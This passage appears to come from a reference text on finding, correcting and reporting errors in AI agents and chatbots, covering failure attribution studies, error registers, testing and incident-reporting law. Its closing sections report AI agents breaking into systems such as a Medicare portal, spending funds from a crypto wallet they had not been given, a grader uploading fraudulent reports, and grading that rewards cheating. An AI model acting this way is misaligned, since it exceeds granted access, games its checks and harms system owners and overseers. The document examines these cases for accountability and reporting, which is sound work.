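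Suppose the shop's agents normally handle such requests correctly 90% of the time, and the checker catches two-thirds of misread dates. The chance of success falls from 90% to 60% at step 1 and to zero at step 4, so the planner is one-third responsible and the checker two-thirds. If the checker caught only one misread date in ten, the chance would fall to 9% at step 1, and the planner's share would be 90%. The same transcript can therefore lead to different verdicts, depending on how reliable the checker usually is.

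Shen and colleagues estimated these probabilities by restarting a coding agent from many points in 47 of its failed runs, with an average of 331 restarts per run. In 17 runs, which they call "cliffs", a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, which they call "erosion", the loss was spread over more steps. The largest drop typically came early, and in 35 runs the agent had not edited any code before that step. In one run, the largest drop came at a file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before the search and in none of 32 from just after it.

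Four language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, read the same 47 runs and looked for the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most. Twenty-six answers reported no mistake. The other 162 each named a step, but the chance of success did not fall at 107 of those steps. The two GPT-6 models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator reported a mistake in only one of those ten runs, but when the researchers tested 10 steps that the annotator had named, they found no drop at 5 of them.

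The measurements improved decisions about when to restart. Restarting where a new attempt was clearly more likely to succeed than continuing raised the estimated success rate from 44% to 57%. This estimate assumes that the restart rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. In 240 real restarts from these points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when it continued. Restarting at a step that a model chose lowered the estimated success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points.

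The exact step remained uncertain even with hundreds of restarts. In simulated repetitions, the procedure placed the largest drop in the chance of success at the same step only 28% of the time, and within three steps of it 47% of the time. The researchers consider the *point of no return* more reliable. This is the earliest step from which the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of success stays below 15%. The study covers one set of programming tasks, and only those that the agent sometimes solved. Results for the models' answers were similar with a second, weaker agent. The cost of restarts will limit the method to important or recurring failures, and the developer must be able to replay them safely.

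### Whether benchmark failures resemble real ones

Some benchmarks get reliable labels by creating failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark covers 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error, and keeps a run only if the inserted error turned success into failure. The step that caused each failure is therefore known, but the selection leaves out failures that build up gradually or need two mistakes.

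Real failures may also have no harmful step to find. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents serving simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They searched each failed run for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%), with a share of about 2% for the shop and nearly 40% for the airline. Most of the other failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early or handed the customer to a person.

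When an agent fails by omission, the step labeled as the error is by convention the one where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. On the researchers' own data, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading any of the steps. They therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule of this kind. For example, if always naming the last step scores 78%, a method with 80% accuracy has gained only two points. By this measure, the methods they tested gained nothing on failures where the agent gave up, although several published methods kept a clear advantage on other data.

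Benchmarks also differ in how they are labelled. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators saw suggestions from three language models before choosing a step, which may have biased their labels towards the models' answers. *AgentAtlas* (2026) suggests that some answers miss by one step only because the model marks the observation that revealed an error, while the label marks the decision that caused it. A failure may also be the fault of the test rather than the agent. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents a judge that can run code to distinguish these cases on programming tasks. Its agreement with human labels reached a kappa of 0.833, but weaker models attributed failures to the task too often.

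ASCon scored 63.3% on one benchmark and 20.1% on another, so a method's benchmark score may not carry over to a company's own failures. The shop could instead take 50 of its failed refund runs, confirm the causes by replay where possible, and measure a method's accuracy on those.

### When faults interact

Experts often disagree about which step was at fault. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper ranks each step by the share of experts who marked it, so steps that all three marked come first.

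Taken together, several answers from a model matched the experts' varied views well. In and colleagues conclude that models had scored badly on other benchmarks mainly because those benchmarks accepted only one answer. That is probably part of the reason, since a benchmark with one label would count either the planner or the checker as a wrong answer in the refund example. It cannot explain the results of Shen and colleagues, who compared the models' answers with the agent's measured chance of success. Agreement with experts is useful for identifying steps that may have caused a failure, but a step that several experts dislike may not have reduced the agent's chance of success.

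Looking for a single faulty step is reasonable when one step accounts for most of the loss. When faults interact, the shop learns more by correcting them both separately and together. With two suspected faults, it can compare four sets of runs: one with no correction, one with the date corrected, one with a working check, and one with both. If either correction alone restores the usual success rate, the shop can choose the cheaper repair or the one that would prevent more errors of other kinds. If it takes both, blaming one agent and fixing only its error would leave the failure in place.

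## Correcting errors and checking the correction

Once the cause of an error is known, someone needs the authority to change the system, and someone has to check that the change worked. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues report on, one participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### What to decide before release

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes four ways in which an organisation can mishandle an error even though its model and infrastructure work. Nobody has set up an alarm for the error, nobody has written down how to respond, the alarm reaches the wrong team, or nobody tested the change before release. In its example, a composite of several companies' experiences, a system began to write longer answers, which took up storage and kept users waiting. No alarm covered answer length, and the team noticed three weeks later while going through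 a backlog of support tickets.

The shop can avoid much of this by setting a baseline and an alarm threshold before it releases its chatbot. The baseline could be a 2% error rate in a trial, and the threshold could be strong evidence that the rate has passed 4%. If the shop chooses the threshold only after errors rise, staff under pressure can argue that the new rate is acceptable.

Each alarm also needs a named person who has to respond by a deadline. Nirujan and colleagues point out that developers, data engineers, domain experts and outside suppliers may share responsibility for a failure, so each can assume that another is dealing with it. *AURA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic tool for recommender systems, likewise requires a named person to be responsible for every repair that goes live, even if a language model suggested it.

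The person on duty should be able to restore the previous version without waiting for a manager. Someone on the team must also be able to read a trace. One workshop participant warned that a shortage of AI experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence".

### The error register

An *error register* lists every confirmed error in the same form, so that staff can count similar errors and see which ones are still open. The entry for request r-4821 might look like this:

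| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error | The chatbot promised a refund within 60 days; the period was 30 |
| Type of error | Wrong policy information |
| Severity | Moderate: the customer could lose money, but the shop can compensate them |
| Evidence | Trace r-4821, order record |
| Cause | Outdated policy page, confirmed by repeated replays with each version of the page |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
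| Immediate correction | Removal of the old page |
| Lasting correction | Automatic expiry dates for policy pages |
| Check | Wrong refund answers per 1,000 refund conversations, for eight weeks |

Each error's entry needs separate fields for the type of error and its cause, because investigators may change their minds about the cause. The entry should also stay open after the immediate correction, because a rollback can leave the original bug unfixed.

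Severity rules determine which entries come first. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends ranking alarms because some are false and the real ones differ greatly in impact. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. If 3 in 1,000 refund conversations contain a wrong answer and each wrong answer costs the shop $25, the risk is 7.5 cents per conversation. They add that most AI agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average can be misleading. The shop should have a separate rule for errors that need attention after a single case, such as a payment to the wrong account.

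### The FRACAS loop

Reliability engineers organise this work as a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system*, or FRACAS. They record each failure and its circumstances, find the cause, correct it, and compare the failure rate before and after. If the rate has not fallen, they go back to the analysis.

Pan, Hong and Xie adapt the loop to AI. A repair can mean changing code, retraining a model, narrowing an agent's permissions or adding a stricter check before the agent acts. *Exposure*, the amount of use in which a failure could occur, can be measured in miles driven, hours of work or tool calls. Earlier evidence of reliability no longer holds when the prompt, model, tools or documents change. If a system updates itself, they would treat each update it keeps as a repair with its own version number and tests.

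### Comparing failure rates before and after

Let N(t) be the number of failures up to time t. A system can fail many times, so N(t) is a *recurrent process*. A correction has worked if N(t) rises more slowly afterwards for the same amount of use.

Suppose software compares every refund answer with the order record. The shop removes the outdated policy page, and some weeks later its supplier replaces the model:

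| Period | Refund conversations | Wrong answers | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 20,000 | 60 | 3.0 |
| After the correction, old model | 8,000 | 12 | 1.5 |
| After the correction, new model | 6,000 | 30 | 5.0 |
| Everything after the correction | 14,000 | 42 | 3.0 |

Wrong answers fell by 30%, from 60 to 42, but only because fewer customers asked about refunds once the January rush was over. The rate per 1,000 conversations stayed at 3.0. This is because the correction seems to have halved the rate, and the new model then more than tripled it, as the separate rates for each model show. The shop would have reported a success if it had used only the raw count, and it might have abandoned a useful correction because the overall rate hadn't changed.

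When there are many periods and versions, the shop can fit a formula such as

expected failures = exposure × exp(α + β × correction + γ × new model),

where "correction" and "new model" are 0 before each change and 1 after it. The correction multiplies the failure rate by e^β, here 0.5, and the new model multiplies it by e^γ, here 3.3. If both changes had gone live on the same day, these data could not separate their effects. The comparison also assumes that customers keep asking similar questions and that the shop looks equally hard for errors throughout. A better monitor would raise the count even if the chatbot had not changed.

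If failures are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correction's effect runs from 0.27 to 0.93, so the correction probably helped. But real failures often come in clusters, which can change the conclusion. Pan, Hong and Xie studied 479 *disengagements*, in which a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had 58, at a rate about seven times higher. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent failures would. After allowing for this, the researchers could not distinguish the trend from zero. They advise continuing to monitor rather than reporting progress.

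With the same degree of clustering, the shop's interval would widen to between about 0.2 and 1.2, and the shop could no longer be confident that the correction had helped. The same arithmetic applies to chatbots, although they differ from these cars and disengagements are not crashes. But public records of AI agents' failures rarely include how much people used the agents, so they usually lack the data needed for this calculation.

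### Turning each error into a test

Once the shop has confirmed an error, it can keep the request as a *regression test* and run it after every later change. It should first check that the test fails on the faulty version. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. For months, 67 of the system's automatic checks had been running empty code, so they always passed. Wu found out only when a new check missed a deliberately planted fault.

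Chawla and Koul's replay tool can turn a recorded incident into a test that makes no model calls, so it can run after every code change at almost no cost. But these tests are narrow. When Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to their repaired tools, such as replacing "more than" with "at least" in a limit, the tests detected 51. None of the undetected alterations let the recorded unsafe action through, but no test built from those recordings could have detected 110 of them, because each recording contains only one input. For example, replaying a refund far above a $500 limit cannot show whether the tool also blocks a refund of exactly $500. The shop should therefore also test variations on each error, including a purchase made exactly 30 days ago.

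Tests that use recorded replies do not test the model either, so the shop also has to ask the live chatbot its questions repeatedly. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests testing both past failures and the system's main tasks, and checking whether answers break rules rather than whether their wording is identical.

The full test suite should run after a repair, especially one written by an AI coding agent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models long chains of programming requests. For every model, the most common first failure in a chain was breaking something that had worked, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures. In 1,111 of 1,251 such breakages, the agent broke behaviour it had added for an earlier request.

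### Why past errors are a poor guide to new ones

Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the system's existing checks could have caught them in advance. Those checks would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, no existing check covered that kind of fault. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents.

The score was zero partly because Wu included only failures that went unnoticed for a time. But it shows that a system can pass thousands of tests and still have serious faults. A person reading the output as an ordinary user found about 70% of the failures, and Wu now devotes 30 minutes a week to reading output this way.

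Simulated customers can also find errors that nobody has recorded. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes simulated users that held long conversations with an application before each release. The conversations exposed invented product features, forgotten context and unsupported claims that ordinary software tests had missed. Huo and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted standard for how much of an agent's behaviour tests should cover, so developers still cannot tell when such testing is enough.

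### Patches that hide a symptom

The shop could add "Never mention 60 days" to the chatbot's prompt. The test based on request r-4821 would then pass, but the outdated page would remain, and it might also list last year's delivery charges. OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins was a similar patch. Such a patch is a reasonable immediate correction if the register still lists the cause as unrepaired.

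Wu separates the trigger of an incident from the design flaw that spreads it and the gap that conceals it. In one case, a malformed character made a request fail. A logging mistake then put the error message among notes for a language model to summarise, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Deleting the character would have removed only the trigger. Sending error messages to a separate log kept them all away from the model, whatever their cause.

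Wu calls a repair "cosmetic" if it deals only with the trigger, because new triggers will keep appearing. Correcting a single instance of a fault may not stop it from recurring either. Two days after Wu fixed a missing line in one script, an automated tool introduced the same fault into eight others. No fault recurred after Wu wrote a program to search all the code for it, but the study covered only eight weeks.

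### Releasing a correction in stages

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends running the tests, releasing a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic, and watching response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. If results get worse, the developer restores the previous prompt. Many teams release agents to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are close by, according to developers interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

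Two days is long enough to notice crashes and frequent errors, but not rarer ones. If the shop has 1,000 refund conversations a day, 5% of them over two days is 100. When n conversations contain no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so 100 conversations without an error are compatible with a 3% error rate. Detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% requires about 1,140 labels, which would take 23 days to collect at 50 conversations a day.

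The observation period should also allow for errors that come to light late, such as the deleted reasoning in idle Claude Code sessions or a false promise of 60 days.

### What teams do in practice

Surveys suggest that more teams record what their agents do than check whether it is right. LangChain surveyed 1,340 people in November and December 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Among those with agents in production, 94% had some form of monitoring and 71.5% had full traces, but only 44.8% evaluated live results, and 22.8% did no evaluation. LangChain sells monitoring tools, so its respondents may be unusually well equipped.

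Of the 20 teams in the case studies by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 15 had no fixed set of test questions and relied on methods such as A/B tests and user feedback. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 young AI companies and found that about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, while another third relied only on a few sample answers that staff checked by hand. A company without criteria has no consistent way to decide what belongs in an error register.

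Rapid change makes corrections harder to check. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) reports that 70% of companies in regulated industries rebuild the software around their agents at least every three months. If complaints take up to 60 days to arrive, a company that rebuilds every three months would have all the complaints about only the first month's answers before the next rebuild. *Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them* (Sekuj, 2026) bases the finding in its title on a survey by the company Monte Carlo. Cleanlab and Monte Carlo both sell products for these problems, so their figures are weaker evidence than the interviews.

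### Costs, incentives and proportionate effort

Checking can cost more than the errors. At $25 each, the shop's 60 wrong answers cost it $1,500. Labelling 1,140 answers at two minutes each takes 38 hours, which costs $1,520 at $40 an hour. The shop would do better to have software compare refund answers with order records and have people check a small sample. Labelling every answer would be far easier to justify for a chatbot that advised on doses of medicine, where errors could do much more harm.

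Organisations also have reasons not to check their systems. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops mentioned pressure to release products quickly and customers who would not pay extra for monitoring. Nirujan and colleagues found that companies may lack incentives to do work that brings no immediate functional benefit.

Rewarding a team for low error counts can discourage it from looking for errors. If 4% of answers are wrong and the team doubles its reviews from 500 answers to 1,000, it will find about 40 errors instead of 20, and so be penalised for checking more. Managers should instead judge the team by the error rate among randomly chosen answers and by how long it takes to correct confirmed errors.

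Some systems don't need the full procedure. One scheme in the review by Nirujan and colleagues requires fairness tests, explanations and human approval for high-risk models, and allows lighter checks for the rest. If the shop uses AI to suggest titles for product photos and an employee edits each one, a named owner, an easy way to report mistakes and the ability to roll back are probably enough. The shop should reconsider if it starts publishing the titles without an employee editing them.

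## Reporting errors across companies and to regulators

The shop can record only its own evidence in its error register. Its suppliers have other evidence about request r-4821, and the customer may have the only record of what the mistake cost.

### Who holds which evidence

| Party | Evidence it holds | What it must pass on | What may prevent this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The answer as displayed, the date, the loss | A screenshot or the request identifier | The customer does not notice the error or know whom to tell |
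| Shop (deployer) | The typed message, prompt, retrieved page and tool replies | The full input that reached the model, with the developer's identifier for the response | Privacy law, or unwillingness to reveal the prompt |
| Search supplier | Its index and each version of a page | The version it returned | A contract that does not require it, or deleted logs |
| Model developer | Serving logs, change log, weights, training data and rewards | The model version and server that answered, and any known fault at that time | Trade secrecy, promises of privacy, or deleted logs |

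The developer needs the full input, not just the sentence about 60 days, to replay the request on a working server. The shop, in turn, needs a list of the affected response identifiers from the developer to work out which customers to contact, because an announcement that 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers in August does not show which requests were affected.

The evidence is more scattered with an agent, because every website or program it used has its own log. Some developers have begun building channels to warn deployers about agents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, explains how a deployer can receive safety alerts in its own systems for each project. The monitoring is asynchronous, so an agent may have finished an action before the alert arrives, and stopping the request does not undo the action.

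Contracts between deployers and developers can block an investigation or make it possible. A deployer that pays the developer not to keep any prompts protects its customers' privacy but leaves the developer with no prompts to examine. The deployer could instead agree with the developer on a shared identifier, a named contact, a deadline for answers and a retention period longer than customers usually take to complain. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the EU's AI Act will require a similar written agreement with component suppliers, covering the necessary information and technical access.

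Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the shop may share a trace if it has a lawful basis and shares only what the purpose requires. It could remove the customer's name and keep the purchase date. Trade secrecy is harder to overcome when the suspected cause is in training, because the developer is unlikely to show its reward scores to a business customer. The developer could still run a test that the business customer proposes and report the result, or let a regulator examine the records in confidence.

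None of this works for copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. The developer has no logs from those copies and cannot count or withdraw them. If it finds a fault, it can publish a warning, but it has no list of the people who need to read it. A company running such a copy controls the application and the server but usually lacks the original training records.

### What the laws require

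| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
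| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The Act's underlying duty has applied since 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
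| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

A "provider" under the AI Act is roughly what this reference calls a developer. High-risk systems include those that score loan applicants, select job candidates or rank emergency calls, as well as safety components of products such as machinery. The shop's refund chatbot is not high-risk, so only consumer law covers its false promise of 60 days.

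Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, a provider could perhaps comply with logs that omit the version of a retrieved document. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A lender that waits two years to learn who defaults could therefore lawfully delete the logs it needs before then.

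Under Article 72, the provider must also have a post-market monitoring plan and collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Much of that data has to come from deployers. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 depend on that classification, so in practice they will cover few systems before the dates in the table. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

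Separate duties already apply to general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce this reporting duty since August 2026. Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice as one way to show compliance. After their first report, signatories send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code also suggests that they look for incidents in news reports, social media and research papers. These public sources are the main ones available for open-weight models.

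California's definition is much narrower. It covers death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases such a risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Nearly all the errors described in earlier sections fall far below that threshold. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year, but outside researchers will learn little about the causes of individual incidents.

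### Reporting before the cause is known

Investigations often last longer than these deadlines. Anthropic announced its first findings about the 2025 serving faults five weeks after the misrouting began. Article 73 therefore does not require proof of the cause. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The first report may be incomplete.

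The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, which makes causation part of the definition. A provider that knows of a death but doubts that its system contributed could therefore argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident, and that the 15- or 10-day reporting period has not started.

Suppose a system wrongly gives 1,000 emergency callers a low priority, and 30 of them die. Among 1,000 similar callers given the right priority, 20 would have died. The errors therefore caused about ten extra deaths. Nobody can tell which ten, but the probability that the error caused any one of the 30 deaths is about one in three, which ought to count as a reasonable likelihood. However, the provider can calculate that probability only after collecting outcomes for many callers, and an investigator who looks at one death at a time may find an adequate medical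 explanation for each.

A useful first report can leave the cause open and give the time, the system's version, the output, the harm, who holds the relevant logs, and the tests under way. The provider should also save a copy of the system before changing it. Article 73 forbids investigations that alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider has told the authorities first. If engineers save the faulty version with its prompt, documents and settings, they can roll back quickly and still rerun the faulty version later.

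### Medical devices

US rules for medical devices set a lower threshold. A manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of receiving information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They have the same deadline for serious injuries, which they normally report to the manufacturer. A report is not an admission that the device was at fault, so manufacturers and hospitals have one less reason to wait until they are certain.

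Error reporting works best when someone can see that an individual device has failed. Suppose an AI tool that looks for cancer in scans examines 200 patients with cancer a year, and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. It will miss 30 cancers instead of 20. Because the tool already missed some cancers, no single miss reveals the decline. Dolin and colleagues point out that checks after release are often manual and sporadic, and that patients may suffer significant harm before clinicians notice a decline.

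Planned surveillance would catch more of these declines, but Dolin and colleagues cite a figure that only 9% of AI tools have plans for it. The figure appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), which examined the FDA's public documents for 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. For 9.0% of the devices, these documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. A manufacturer may have had a plan that the public documents omitted, and a plan need not include a prospective study. The figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders can rarely see how a manufacturer will monitor its tool, but weaker evidence that 91% of tools go unmonitored.

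### Public incident databases

Public databases cover a wider range of errors than the laws do, but they depend on what others choose to publish. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents draws on news articles and uses AI to write summaries and explain each label. According to the summary in its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access at companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal. The explanation attributes the events to a malfunction or failure of containment. That describes the type of event, but an engineer would need to know which control failed and why.

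The monitor also includes hazards and warnings. For example, the OECD's entry *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025) covers Sam Altman's advice to limit an agent's access to email. A rise in entries can therefore reflect more errors, more news coverage or more public warnings. The AI Incident Database, a separate project, accepts submissions from the public, which editors review and link to published reports. It can therefore include cases that a news search would miss, but its editors have no right to see a company's logs.

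There seems to be no published figure for how often these databases record a technical cause. They probably rarely do, because their sources rarely contain one. Even the tribunal that examined Air Canada's chatbot could not have supplied a technical cause.

Specialised lists have the same limit. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from documents that Anthropic published with three of its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies shared anonymously. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It reports that public accounts often contained too little information to grade incidents confidently, and it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or withheld. Companies that publish more will also appear more often, so Anthropic's 21 entries are not evidence that its agents behave worse than OpenAI's.

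*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems along seven dimensions, including who reports, whether near misses count, whether anyone enforces reporting, and what happens after a report is made. Enforcement and follow-up matter most for attribution, because a regulator with the right powers can ask for the trace when a report is vague, whereas an editor can only publish the report as it is.

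### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI began to publish individual cases of misbehaviour after outsiders had found one. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which held enough evidence to expose what had happened. They published their report on 4 September 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that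 departs from what its developer intended.

On 16 September OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. The framework is voluntary and covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most took place in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest cases all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether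 it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

In another case, which OpenAI rated critical, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model graded the responses and marked some correct and others incorrect, which suggests that training may have caused the behavior. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes on the Hugging Face breach, argues that when a grader misses cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. This explanation is plausible, but only OpenAI has the reward records needed to test it. Graders can misbehave too. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

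The 19 cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because OpenAI selected them and the count was published without a matching measure of how much the agents ran. The cluster in May and June may reflect the models in use then, or OpenAI may have searched that period most thoroughly.

### The Medicare portal breach

The best-documented delay in reporting concerns an Australian government website. The agent responsible was internal, in training or evaluation, and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It was therefore not a deployed system in the sense used here, but it could reach real systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament in November. Dates are in Australian time, so some accounts put the breach on 18 June.

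| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending breaks into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
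| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach after the fact, not through an alarm while it was happening. It came up in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which the company began after the Hugging Face breach in July. The saved records made the discovery possible, but nobody had checked them for this kind of behaviour in time. OpenAI later extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which implies that some had gone unmonitored, as Forlini's account shows.

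The 29 days between the internal record and the email are harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises the company's account, OpenAI wanted to finish investigating and then send the agencies a detailed report. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its eventual email had only five paragraphs, though it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A shorter warning in August would have let the agency start closing the hole about four weeks earlier.

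OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the message waited about 36 hours. The agency then spent several days verifying the vulnerability. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency did not ask OpenAI for further details until 22 September, although OpenAI had the agent's trace and the agency had the server. The Australian side therefore added to the delay, but the report reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email, whereas 83 days had passed before OpenAI sent it.

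OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, still called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) on 28 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

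Kwon's promises included reporting incidents immediately. In Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, the consultant Des Viranna objects that the commitments came "only when a parliament asked for them". That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI had set out changes eight days before the hearing, though only after the breach was public.

California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report this breach, because nobody was hurt and the agent broke into someone else's server rather than deceiving its developer. Even when the California, New York and EU rules do apply, the developer reports to a public authority, which may not be the organisation whose system needs repair. Australia's government plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027. A duty to warn the owner of an affected system within days, before the investigation is complete,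 would address the longest avoidable delay in the Medicare case.
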